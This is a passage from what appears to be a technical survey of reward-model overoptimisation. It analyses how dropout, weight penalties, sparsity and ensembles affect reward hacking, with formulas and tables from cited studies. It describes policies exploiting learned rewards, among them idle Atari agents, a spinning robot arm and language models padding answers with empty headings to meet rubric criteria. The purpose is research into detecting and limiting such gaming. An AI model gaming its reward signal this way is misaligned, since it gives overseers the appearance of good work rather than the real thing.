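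In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward that optimisation reached grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$ in the number of comparisons $M$, so each further gain requires multiplying the dataset. The trend persisted for the two smaller models when 33.6% of the labels were wrong, although the fit was looser.

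This result is reassuring about random errors, but the noise in Aouad and colleagues' experiments depended only on the gap in true reward and did not favour any particular feature. Best-of-$n$ sampling also puts only mild optimisation pressure on a reward model. They chose among at most 8,192 answers written by an ordinary language model, whereas the policies that spun the robot arm trained for a million steps.

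*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested random errors more directly by swapping up to half the labels in a standard dataset of human preferences. The average score gap between better and worse answers halved when 16.3% of pairs were mislabelled for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were mislabelled for one with 2 billion. The models also had different architectures, so size may not explain the difference. A stable gap is not clearly good either, since a well-calibrated model should become less confident as its labels get noisier.

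The same experiment also shows that a reward model can depend on a distractor even when the labels don't favour it. The correlation between reward and answer length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were swapped, which left no information in the labels about length or about which answer was better. The dependence on length probably came from the pretrained network, and the labels contained nothing to correct it.

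A reward model can also be too large for its training data. *SoliReward* (2025) trained reward models for generated video and found large gains from 1 to 8 billion parameters but little from 8 to 14 billion. On data unlike the training set, the score gap between good and bad videos shrank at the largest size, which the paper describes as a possible sign of overfitting.

Evidence on memorisation is mixed. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a commercial language model, says that its reward model collapsed catastrophically when trained on the same data a second time. Gao and colleagues found that training for four passes instead of one did not change true reward, while four times as much new data helped substantially. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) finds that reward models mainly memorise pairs with a large score gap, along with shortcuts specific to one dataset. Those shortcuts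 raise scores on benchmarks that resemble the training data, so they may partly explain a larger model's better benchmark result.

### What could reconcile the results

These findings are compatible if size has two effects. A larger pretrained model is better at recognising what makes an answer good, so it can use the causal features more easily. It can also fit more wrong labels and rare exceptions, so its behaviour outside the data depends more on which of many equally good fits training happens to find. The first effect should outweigh the second when the model is pretrained, the comparisons are plentiful and the policy stays near the data, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Tien and colleagues' networks started from random weights, learned from at most 324 trajectories and had to score policies that moved far from those trajectories, so a larger network brought less benefit and more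 risk.

The composition of the data should matter more than its size. If the better option has less of the distractor in many comparisons, a model that relies on the distractor loses accuracy, and extra capacity helps it find the causal feature. If such comparisons are rare, a large model can memorise them and keep relying on the distractor. This would also explain why balancing the groups reversed the effect of model size in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

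A direct test would use one family of pretrained models and a task with a known true reward. It would vary model size, the rate and type of label errors, and the share of comparisons in which the distractor disagrees with the label, then train new policies on each frozen reward. If this account is right, larger models should do better when disagreement is common and worse when it is rare and the labels favour the distractor. The studies above varied these factors separately or in pairs, mostly on different kinds of models, so they cannot show how large each effect is.

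## Dropout, weight penalties and sparse inputs

Regularisation changes training to favour less extreme functions among those that fit the data. Common methods for reward models are penalising large weights, applying dropout, and cutting most of the connections from the inputs. These methods can stop a model from learning patterns that arise by chance in a small dataset. But they add no information about which inputs matter, so when a distractor correlates with the reward throughout the training data, the model usually still relies on it, and sometimes relies on it more.

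### Setting the strength of a weight penalty

Christiano and colleagues set aside 1/e of the comparisons (about 37%, or about 258 of 700) as validation data for each reward model. They add a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, and adjust $\lambda$ until the validation loss is 10% to 50% higher than the training loss. For some tasks they also use dropout.

If the training loss is 0.40 per comparison, the validation loss should be between 0.44 and 0.60. A higher validation loss means the model has memorised too much of its training data and needs a stronger penalty, while a lower one may mean the penalty is preventing the model from fitting real patterns.

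This rule controls only narrow overfitting, because a distractor that helps to predict the labels lowers both the training loss and the validation loss. Tien and colleagues also tuned a weight penalty on validation data, and their robot arm still learned to spin.

A weight penalty can even make a distractor relatively more important. Take the earlier spin example, with a weight of 1.0 on closeness and 0.05 on spin speed, and suppose a linear model fits these scores by minimising the mean squared error plus the penalty. For uncorrelated inputs, the penalty multiplies each weight by

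$$\frac{v}{v+\lambda},$$

where $v$ is the input's variance in the training data. Closeness has a variance of 0.083 and spin speed 0.333, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the weights fall to 0.45 and 0.038. The causal feature loses more than half its weight and the distractor less than a quarter.

This result depends on the units. If the designer measured spin in units ten times as large, the variance of spin would be 100 times smaller and the same penalty would cut spin's effect by 97%. Rescaling all inputs to the same variance removes this dependence, but the penalty then shrinks both weights in the same proportion.

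### How dropout works

Dropout adds random noise to training. Applied to the inputs, it works as follows:

1. For each training example, set each input to zero with probability $p$.
2. Divide the remaining inputs by $1-p$, so that each input keeps the same value on average.
3. Calculate the loss and update the weights.
4. Choose a new random set of inputs to switch off for the next example.

After training, the model normally uses all its inputs. The same procedure can switch off hidden units inside a network.

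In a linear model with squared error, the average effect of dropout has an exact formula. Let $x_{ij}$ be the value of input $j$ in example $i$, and $y_i$ the score to predict. With dropout, the input equals $x_{ij}/(1-p)$ with probability $1-p$ and zero otherwise. Its mean is still $x_{ij}$, and its variance is $\frac{p}{1-p}x_{ij}^2$. The expected squared error is the error of the average prediction plus the variance of the prediction, so the expected loss is

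$$\sum_i\Big(y_i-\sum_j w_jx_{ij}\Big)^2+\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2\sum_i x_{ij}^2 .$$

The second term is a penalty on squared weights. Its strength is 0.11 at $p=0.1$, 1 at $p=0.5$ and 9 at $p=0.9$. Unlike an ordinary weight penalty, it also depends on the size of each input, so a change of units makes no difference.

When the inputs are uncorrelated and measured from their averages, this penalty multiplies every weight by $1-p$. With $p=0.5$, the reward in the spin example becomes 0.5 times closeness plus 0.025 times spin speed. Every score halves, so their order stays the same and an arm spinning at 100 still scores higher than one that reaches the target. Christiano and colleagues rescale the learned reward to a constant standard deviation before training the policy, which would undo the halving.

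### Errors that dropout can and cannot remove

Dropout helps when a model fits its training data with large weights that cancel out. Suppose two irrelevant sensors always give the same reading in training, and the reward model gives them weights of +10 and −10. Their contributions cancel on every training example, so the loss without dropout is the same as if both weights were zero. If the readings later differ by 0.1, the reward changes by 1.0. Dropout often switches off one sensor and leaves the other on, so these weights raise the training loss, and the best weights are then zero.

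Weights that cancel each other out are a particular risk when a model has more inputs than comparisons, because many combinations of weights then fit the labels perfectly. Dropout on the inputs limits the damage from chance correlations because the model can't rely on a precise combination of inputs when any of them may be off. Dropout on hidden units similarly stops a network from relying on a precise combination of units to memorise one comparison.

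A correlated distractor is a different matter. Take the extreme case in which a causal feature $x$ and a distractor $z$ have the same value in every training example, and the true reward is $x$. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. With dropout, the best weights are

$$w_x=w_z=\frac{1-p}{2-p},$$

or 0.47 each at $p=0.1$ and 0.33 each at $p=0.5$. The distractor always gets half of the total weight, because splitting the weight equally minimises the sum of squares.

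If the distractor reverses outside the training data, so that $z=-x$, the two contributions cancel and the learned reward is zero everywhere. If $z$ becomes independent of $x$ but keeps the same variance, the learned reward has a correlation of 0.71 with the true one. Dropout therefore rules out both the worst solution, in which the model relies only on the distractor and the reward reverses with it, and the correct solution, in which the model relies only on $x$. A policy that can push $z$ far beyond its training range can still exploit the learned reward, because half the weight is on $z$.

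Dropout can also make a model rely on a distractor that it would otherwise ignore. Suppose both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the true reward is again $x$. With unlimited data and no dropout, the model learns the correct weights of 1 and 0. Dropout with $p=0.5$ changes them to 0.47 and 0.13, or to 0.37 and 0.28 if the correlation is 0.9. This happens for the same reason as with the ridge penalty in the previous section, and dropout with $p=1/3$ gives exactly the weights in that example.

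A designer who suspects that an input is a distractor could give it a higher dropout rate. With two identical features, a rate of 0.1 for the cause and 0.9 for the distractor gives weights of 0.89 and 0.01, so reversing the distractor barely changes the reward. But this requires knowing which input is the distractor, in which case removing it is simpler.

Some errors do not come from the model's choice of inputs. In the feeding task, the model rewarded moving the spoon past the mouth because it had learned a signed distance instead of an absolute one. Dropout can shrink the model's response to that input but does not make the model use the input's absolute value. Dropout also cannot supply a causal feature that the designer has withheld.

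The formula is only approximate for preference comparisons. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the extra loss on a comparison is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(1-P)\times\text{variance of the score difference due to dropout},$$

where $P$ is the predicted probability that the first option wins. The factor in front of the variance is 0.125 when $P=0.5$ and only 0.005 when $P=0.99$. Dropout therefore restrains the model mainly on comparisons it finds close, and the shrinkage of different weights is no longer exactly proportional. Identical features still get identical weights, because swapping them does not change the loss.

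The effect of dropout also depends on how often the dropout mask changes. Suppose one input is 1 throughout one 50-step trajectory and 0 throughout the other. If one mask applies to every step of both trajectories, the variance of the difference in predicted return is proportional to $50^2=2{,}500$. If the mask changes at every step, much of the noise averages out and the variance is proportional to 50. Two implementations with the same dropout rate can therefore regularise a reward model very differently.

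### Dropout as a measure of uncertainty

Dropout can also show when a reward model is uncertain. In Monte Carlo dropout, also called Bayesian dropout, dropout stays on after training. The model scores the same trajectory many times with different units off, and a wide spread of scores indicates uncertainty. Unlike an ensemble, this method needs only one trained network.

The linear case reveals a weakness. The standard deviation of the scores is

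$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2x_j^2}.$$

The standard deviation of the score under dropout measures how much the score depends on individual inputs, not how much evidence supports their weights. In the spin example with $p=0.5$, a folded arm spinning at 100 gets a score of 5 with a standard deviation of 5. A causal feature that contributed 5 would give the same standard deviation, however many comparisons supported its weight, so the standard deviation is of limited use as a warning.

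Brown, Coleman and colleagues make a similar point in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), citing earlier work which showed that the spread need not shrink to zero as data accumulate. They compared dropout with an ensemble and with their own method, Bayesian REX, on five Atari games. Each method learned from 12 ranked demonstrations per game, with the score hidden.

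Bayesian REX first trains a network to summarise each game image in 64 numbers. It then draws 200,000 sets of weights on those numbers, in proportion to how well each set explains the rankings. The ensemble consists of five networks with different starting weights and training clips. The dropout model switches off half the units in its last layer at a time, keeping the same units off for every frame of both trajectories in a comparison.

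The table shows the average game score over 30 attempts for policies trained on each learned reward. For Bayesian REX, it shows the score of the better of two policies, one trained on the average reward function and the other on the most probable one.

| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,870.3 | 5,925.0 | 7,243.1 |
| Breakout | 32 | 393.1 | 253.7 | 52.6 |
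| Enduro | 84 | 487.7 | 281.5 | 111.8 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 734.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,118.8 | 1,164.8 | 387.5 |

Dropout gave the best policy in Beam Rider but did much worse than the ensemble in three other games. In Space Invaders, it did worse than the best demonstration. The comparison does not isolate the effect of dropout, because Bayesian REX also used extra training tasks to learn its summary of the images, and the ensemble trained on short clips instead of whole demonstrations.

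Brown and colleagues also tested whether each method could detect a policy that exploits the learned reward. In many Atari games, longer play is correlated with a higher score, so a reward model may assign a small reward to every frame. A policy that does nothing can then accumulate a large learned reward without scoring a point. In Beam Rider, such a policy survives for 99,994 steps, until the emulator stops the game.

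To detect this, they calculated the 5th percentile of each policy's predicted returns, a pessimistic estimate that should be low for a risky policy. In the next table, the first number in each pair is for a competent policy partly trained on the true reward, and the second is for the policy that does nothing. The methods use different scales, so only the two numbers within a cell are comparable.

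| Game | Bayesian REX | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 31.5 / −1,557.1 | −304.0 / −5,643.7 | 11.0 / −3,385.7 |
| Breakout | 6.2 / 1.0 | −2,140.0 / −95,987.2 | 28.5 / 3,912.4 |
| Enduro | 192.9 / −31.7 | 270.3 / −3,875.9 | 422.3 / 849.8 |

Dropout detected the exploits in Beam Rider and Space Invaders but missed the one in Seaquest. In Breakout and Enduro, doing nothing scored higher than competent play. These failures probably occurred because all the thinned networks share the weights of one trained network. If most of them give a small reward for every frame, the rewards add up to a large total whichever units are off.

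The ensemble rated the idle policy below the competent one in all five games, but in Beam Rider it also rated the competent policy as riskier than a much worse one. Bayesian REX missed the exploit in Seaquest, where its estimate was 842.5 for idle play and 25.3 for competent play. After Brown and colleagues added a single ranked example of idle play, the estimate for idle play fell to −578.2.

### Using dropout to choose comparisons

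An uncertainty estimate can also help to select comparisons for people to label. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, compared ensembles and dropout for this purpose, using recorded trajectories instead of new ones. They searched the recordings for pairs on which seven networks, or 30 dropout passes through one network, disagreed most about which was better, then labelled those pairs using the true reward. After several rounds, they trained a policy on the same recordings with the learned reward.

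They first checked whether the learned reward mattered. On many standard datasets, a policy trained with a constant reward did about as well as one trained with the true reward, because the algorithm mostly copied the recorded actions. The next table covers the five datasets where they judged that a trivial reward did clearly worse. A score of 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward, and 0 matches random behaviour.

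| Dataset | Random pairs | Ensemble disagreement | Dropout disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 88.0 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 52.6 |
| Half Cheetah, random data | 96.1 | 113.7 | 84.4 |
| Traffic merging | 110.1 | 89.0 | 86.2 |
| Robot kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 48.5 |

Choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement beat random pairs on four of the five datasets, while dropout disagreement beat them on only one. Each figure averages three runs, so individual results are fragile. On the kitchen task, dropout disagreement scores higher than random pairs, 82.6 against 75.2, when the average gives less weight to extreme runs. In a pilot study, six people labelled pairs in the medium maze. Average raw scores were 119.8 for random pairs, 117.3 for ensemble disagreement and 105.8 for dropout disagreement, compared with 134.6 for the true reward.

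In the medium maze, choosing pairs by dropout disagreement raised held-out accuracy to 0.795 after ten rounds, compared with 0.686 for random pairs and 0.783 for ensemble disagreement, but the resulting policy was much worse than the one trained with random pairs. On the kitchen task, dropout disagreement led to the highest accuracy, 0.990. As in Tien and colleagues' experiments, held-out accuracy was a poor predictor of how well the policy performed.

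The ranking of methods also depended on the policy-learning algorithm. Shin and colleagues report that dropout did better than ensembles overall with a second algorithm, though the results varied greatly and dropout disagreement scored 1.6 in the medium maze. Dropout was a less reliable way to choose comparisons with the main algorithm, but these experiments do not establish that it is always worse.

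### Dropout while the reward model scores a policy

Keeping dropout on while a policy trains against the reward model slightly changes the reward function at every step. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that this does not stop the policy from exploiting the reward model. They cite an earlier experiment in which an image generator collapsed to a narrow set of images even with dropout rates above 95% in the reward model.

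Their argument is short. Let $r_u(x)$ be the reward for image $x$ when the random choice of units to switch off is $u$. This choice does not depend on the image, so the expected reward of a generator is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[r_u(x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\tilde r(x)\big],\qquad \tilde r(x)=\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[r_u(x)\big].$$

The function $\tilde r$ is the reward averaged over all possible dropout masks, and it does not change during training. Maximising the expected reward with dropout therefore means maximising another fixed reward function, which the generator can also exploit. For a linear reward model with the usual rescaling, $\tilde r$ equals the original reward, so dropout only adds noise.

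The argument does not imply that $\tilde r$ is as easy to exploit as the original, because in a nonlinear network the average over thinned networks can differ from the full network's output and may be a better or worse reward function. The argument also does not establish how quickly a policy finds an exploit.

Jena and colleagues argue that reward hacking is inevitable whenever training only maximises expected reward, because the best strategy is to produce the highest-scoring image every time. Their argument proves a loss of variety, which would occur even with the true reward, but it does not show that every learned reward favours something people do not want.

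### Rubric Dropout

Randomness can still affect the course of training, because each update uses one random version of the reward rather than the average. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models in *Rubric Dropout*. Their reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to the prompt. A second language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

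The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, marked answers to a separate set of test questions. Its score stands in for the true reward.

Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model on the medical test peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined. The training judge's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%. On the science test, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Answers from late in training often consisted of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which meet criteria such as being well organised but contain little information.

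Rubric Dropout removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step, always leaving at least three. The training algorithm generates 16 answers to each prompt and rewards each answer relative to the others, so all 16 must be scored on the same criteria. The table gives the stronger judge's average score, in percent, between steps 400 and 600. Each cell lists results for no dropout, about 30% dropout and about 50% dropout.

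| Parameters | Medical test | Science test |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 / 29.2 / 30.1 | 50.4 / 56.8 / 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 / 23.9 / 26.2 | 41.6 / 47.0 / 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 / 18.0 / 16.3 | 34.4 / 36.8 / 37.8 |

Almost all of these figures come from single runs. Yang and colleagues did the 4-billion-parameter medical run with 50% dropout twice, and it scored 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The 3.1-point gap between the two identical set-ups is larger than every gain on the medical test, so those gains may be due to chance. The largest model's gains of 6.4 and 7.0 points on the science test are better evidence. The best dropout rate is also uncertain, because the 8-billion-parameter model's medical scores were similar at 20% (28.7), 40% (28.5) and 60% (27.7).

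Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. With 50% dropout, the largest model still fell 16.4 points from its peak on the science test. Its best score without dropout was 67.5, about ten points above the later average with dropout. Stopping training near the peak would therefore have worked better than using dropout for anyone able to run occasional checks with a stronger judge.

The gains were largest on criteria that require substance. At step 600, 50% dropout raised the share of criteria that the largest model met from 31.3% to 44.0% for awareness of the patient's context, but only from 35.4% to 35.9% for communication.

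A calculation by Yang and colleagues suggests why dropout might slow exploitation. For one answer, let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $\delta_k$ be the answer's mark on it minus the average mark in the group. The answer's advantage over the group is $u=\sum_k w_k\delta_k$. If dropout removes each criterion independently with probability $f$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u_{\text{dropout}}]=(1-f)\,u,\qquad \operatorname{Var}[u_{\text{dropout}}]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2 .$$

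Suppose one answer gains an advantage of 4 from a single criterion, while another gains 1 from each of four criteria. At $f=0.5$, both have an expected advantage of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The training signal is noisier for the answer that depends on one criterion, which may slow progress towards such answers.

As Jena and colleagues argue, dropout does not change the optimum of the expected reward before the algorithm rescales each group's rewards. Any benefit must therefore come from the noise or from this rescaling, and could fade with enough training. It was still present after two passes through the training data, the longest training that Yang and colleagues tested. They present the noise explanation as an intuition and did not test it separately.

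Duplicate criteria weaken the method just as identical features defeat ordinary dropout. If three criteria express the same requirement, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group together, which raises that chance to 50%. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout across the six combinations of test and model size. But in the one setting where each method was run twice, Block Dropout scored lower in the earlier pair of runs, at 25.1 against 26.2.

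### L1 penalties and sparse inputs

Dropout and squared-weight penalties shrink weights but rarely make them exactly zero. An L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, can remove an input because it pushes small weights toward zero as hard as large ones. The push from a squared penalty becomes negligible as a weight approaches zero.

In the spin example, when a linear model minimises half the mean squared error plus an L1 penalty with $\lambda=0.02$, the weight on spin falls from 0.05 to exactly zero, so spinning faster no longer earns reward. The weight on closeness falls from 1.0 to 0.76. L1 regularisation could also remove a weak causal feature, such as the small torque penalty in Reacher.

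An L1 penalty does not protect against a correlated distractor. If the cause and the distractor are identical in training, the penalty is the same however a given total weight is split between them, as long as both weights are positive. If the distractor's values are 10% larger, the model needs a smaller weight to get the same score from it, so the penalty is lowest when the model uses the distractor alone, and the learned reward then reverses when the distractor does.

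Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, propose another way to remove inputs, called R2N, short for "robust to noise". It works on the connections between the inputs and the first layer of the reward model:

1. Cut 80% of these connections at random before training.
2. After every 100 updates, remove the 20% of remaining connections with the smallest weights.
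3. Add the same number of new connections where the gradient is largest, meaning where a new connection would reduce the loss fastest.

R2N also prunes and regrows the input connections of the networks that choose actions and estimate future rewards. In tests, the reward model's connections gradually shifted from noise inputs to relevant ones.

The tests used five simulated control tasks with added random inputs, which made up 90% of all inputs in the first three tasks and 70% in the last two. Each task used between 400 and 10,000 preference labels, generated from the true reward. Muslimani and colleagues added each method to PEBBLE, a standard algorithm for learning from preferences. DropConnect switches off random connections during training instead of whole inputs or units. "Fixed sparsity" cuts a random 80% of the connections and never changes which ones are cut. The table gives the final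 true returns, averaged over 14 runs for PEBBLE and five for each of the other methods.

| Task | PEBBLE | L1 penalty | DropConnect | Fixed sparsity | R2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 660 | 690 | 720 | 738 | 730 |
| Walker | 341 | 340 | 253 | 368 | 435 |
| Cheetah | 238 | 240 | 219 | 377 | 385 |
| Quadruped | 185 | 218 | 208 | 284 | 356 |
| Humanoid | 6 | 8 | 8 | 81 | 155 |

R2N had the highest return on four of these tasks, and L1 and DropConnect helped little on most of them. But fixed random sparsity nearly matched R2N on Cartpole and Cheetah, even though it doesn't select relevant inputs. On those tasks, most of the benefit seems to come from having fewer connections. Choosing which connections to keep appears to matter more on Humanoid, where R2N's lead over fixed sparsity was statistically significant.

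The comparison with L1 and DropConnect is also uneven, because Muslimani and colleagues applied those two only to the reward model, but applied R2N and fixed sparsity to the networks that learn the policy as well. On Cheetah, applying R2N only to the reward model gave a return of 265, compared with 238 for PEBBLE in that experiment. Both figures have standard errors of more than 20, so the difference could easily be chance. Applying R2N only to the policy's networks gave 327, and applying it to both gave 385. Most of the improvement therefore came from helping the policy cope with noisy inputs, though a sparse reward model added something once the policy's networks were sparse.

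The effect of more comparisons also suggests that chance correlations in the reward model were not the main obstacle. With 90% noise on Cheetah, increasing the number of comparisons from 100 to 10,000 raised PEBBLE's return only from 176 to 277. Having 100 times as many independent comparisons should make chance correlations about ten times smaller, so the return should probably have risen much more if they had been the main obstacle.

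R2N's advantage grew with the share of noise. The next table shows returns on Cheetah with 1,000 comparisons.

| Share of noise inputs | PEBBLE | R2N |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 765 | 710 |
| 20% | 737 | 757 |
| 50% | 678 | 737 |
| 70% | 474 | 598 |
| 90% | 238 | 385 |
| 95% | 109 | 280 |

At 95% noise, R2N's return was more than twice PEBBLE's but still well under half of what either method achieved without noise. The 95% test did not include L1 or DropConnect.

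Results were weaker when the noise resembled real inputs. Muslimani and colleagues recorded the values of each relevant feature in a trained agent and drew the noise from the same distributions. On Cheetah with 90% noise and 4,000 comparisons, R2N's return fell from 434 with ordinary noise to 220, and PEBBLE's from 263 to 94. On Walker with this kind of noise, R2N did no better than PEBBLE, even after 10,000 comparisons.

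These imitation features have the same range of values as real features, but they are still noise that is independent of the reward and that the policy cannot influence. The experiments therefore do not show how R2N handles a distractor that correlates with the reward, or a feature like spin speed that a policy can push out of range. R2N might well keep such features, since it adds connections wherever they reduce the loss on the labels.

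### Regularising the hidden states of language models

A language reward model has no short list of inputs to prune. It usually starts as a pretrained language model, which turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Designers replace its word-predicting output layer with one that returns a single score. The new layer starts with random weights, and training the model on a limited set of comparisons can distort the hidden states learned in pretraining.

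*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) keeps the original word-prediction layer alongside the new scoring layer to prevent overfitting. Both layers use the same hidden states, and the training loss combines the preference loss with a text-generation loss. The reward model therefore has to preserve information useful for writing answers while it learns to score them. In the paper's experiments, this method improved accuracy on comparisons unlike the training data and reduced over-optimisation.

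Unlike dropout, this method uses what the language model learned from its original training text as well as the preference labels. This should help when fitting a small set of comparisons would otherwise damage useful features. It is less likely to help with a distractor that the pretrained model already represents well, such as answer length. If a reward model's dependence on length comes from the pretrained network, as it probably did in *Aligning to Illusions*, preserving the hidden states could preserve that dependence too.

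## Reward ensembles

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Averaging the scores reduces errors that differ between members, such as the arbitrary scores that separately trained networks give to situations missing from their training data. It does not reduce errors that all members share, and reward models trained on the same comparisons share many errors. In most experiments, policies trained on an ensemble do better than those trained on a single reward model, but with enough optimisation they can still exploit the ensemble.

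### How the members differ

Identical models make identical errors, so the members of an ensemble must differ. The easiest way to vary them is to change the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Designers can also resample the data, drawing comparisons with replacement until the sample is as large as the original dataset. Such a sample includes only about 63% of the distinct comparisons, some of them several times, so each member learns from less information. For this reason, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained every member on the full dataset and varied only the seed.

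For language models, changing the seed has a limited effect because the members usually start from the same pretrained network. The seed then affects only the new output layer and the order of the comparisons. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore also built ensembles from networks pretrained with different seeds. These members vary more because they differ in their starting weights and in the sample of text they learned from, but they take far more compute to train.

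### Combining the scores

Let $r_k(x)$ be the score that member $k$ gives to option $x$, in an ensemble of $K$ members. Three common rules are the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$\bar r(x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K r_k(x),\qquad r_{\min}(x)=\min_k r_k(x),\qquad r_{\text{pen}}(x)=\bar r(x)-\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K\big(r_k(x)-\bar r(x)\big)^2 .$$

The penalty is $\lambda$ times the variance of the members' scores. The following invented example has five members and $\lambda=0.5$, and a different option scores highest under each rule.

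| Option | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13, 2, 2, 2, 1 | **4.0** | 1 | −6.2 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | **3** | 3.0 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4, 2 | 3.6 | 2 | **3.3** |

Option A has the highest mean because of a single score of 13, which may well be an error. Ranking by the minimum score avoids such errors as long as at least one member does not overrate the option. But this uses only one of the five scores for each option, so C ranks below B even though four of the five members prefer C.

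The variance penalty depends on the units of the scores. If every score were ten times as large, B would get 30 and C would get 4, because variance grows with the square of the scores. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the standard deviation instead. On the scores in the table, that rule would select B.

The minimum and the penalty also require the members to have a common zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss leaves arbitrary. One member may score every answer to a prompt 10 points higher than another. This does not change which answer has the highest mean, but the minimum then comes from the lowest-scoring member for every answer. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small multiple of $(r(\text{winner})+r(\text{loser}))^2$ to the training loss, which pulls the average score of each pair towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating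 the uncertainty of language reward models, warns that practitioners often overlook this step and that members may then appear to disagree when they do not.

### What averaging can remove

Suppose each member's score equals the true reward plus an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the mean's error is

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\Big(K\sigma^2+K(K-1)\rho\sigma^2\Big)=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

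If each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$, averaging five members reduces the variance to $0.2\sigma^2$ when the errors are independent, but only to $0.84\sigma^2$ when their correlation is 0.8. The standard deviation falls by 55% in the first case and 8% in the second. Adding more members hardly helps when errors are strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, even a hundred members leave a variance of $0.802\sigma^2$. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of members, $K/(1+(K-1)\rho)$, where $K$ is the number of members and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Five members with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

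*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains theoretically why averaging reward models helps. If a learned reward is close to the true one on the starting policy's answers, the gains from optimising it carry over to the true reward. The paper also derives how quickly the benefit of averaging grows with the number of models. However, averaging can only remove variation between training runs, so any bias that every run shares remains in the mean.

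Correlated errors are also harder to detect. Under the same assumptions, the expected variance of the members' scores around their mean is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(K-1)/K$. For five members this is $0.8\sigma^2$ with independent errors and $0.16\sigma^2$ with a correlation of 0.8. The members disagree much less in the second case, although their mean is much less accurate.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can identify a shared error. If five models all score one answer three points above another, the first answer may really be three points better, or all five models may overrate it by three points. The scores are the same either way, so telling the two apart requires outside information.

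If someone picks the best of $n$ answers by the ensemble's mean score, and the errors are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected overestimate of the selected answer is at most $\sqrt{2v\ln n}$, where $v$ is the variance of the mean score's error. With 1,000 answers, this limit is $3.7\sigma$ for a single model, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one model's error. It falls to $1.7\sigma$ for five members with independent errors, but only to $3.4\sigma$ if their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8.

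### An ensemble in the spin example

The loss of the linear reward model from the spin example normally has a single minimum, so five models trained with different seeds end up with the same weights, and the ensemble is no better than one model. Resampling the data gives the models different weights, but the average of those weights is close to the weights learned from the full dataset, so the ensemble's mean reward is still close to that of a single model trained on all the data.

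Resampling can make the other rules useful. Suppose it produces five members with spin speed weights of 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.10. An arm spinning at 100, far from the target, gets scores of 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10, while a motionless arm at the target gets 1 from every member. The spinning arm has the higher mean, 5 against 1. But the arm at the target has the higher minimum, 1 against 0, and also scores higher on the mean minus half the variance, 1 against −1.8.

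This works because the weight on spin came from chance, so it varies between samples of the data. If labellers consistently favoured faster arms, all five weights might lie between 0.048 and 0.052. The spinning arm's lowest score would then be 4.8, and all three rules would select it.

Many different neural networks can fit the same data, so training with different random seeds can produce different reward functions, especially in situations that the data do not cover. Averaging these reward functions is most useful in those situations.

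### False rewards in unvisited cells

McKinney and colleagues demonstrated this in a grid world called Stay Inside. A wall with a two-cell gap divides a 20 × 20 grid into an inner and an outer half, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner half. The reward model learned from 2,500 comparisons of the original agent's trajectories. Because that agent usually stayed inside, the comparisons contained little information about the outer half.

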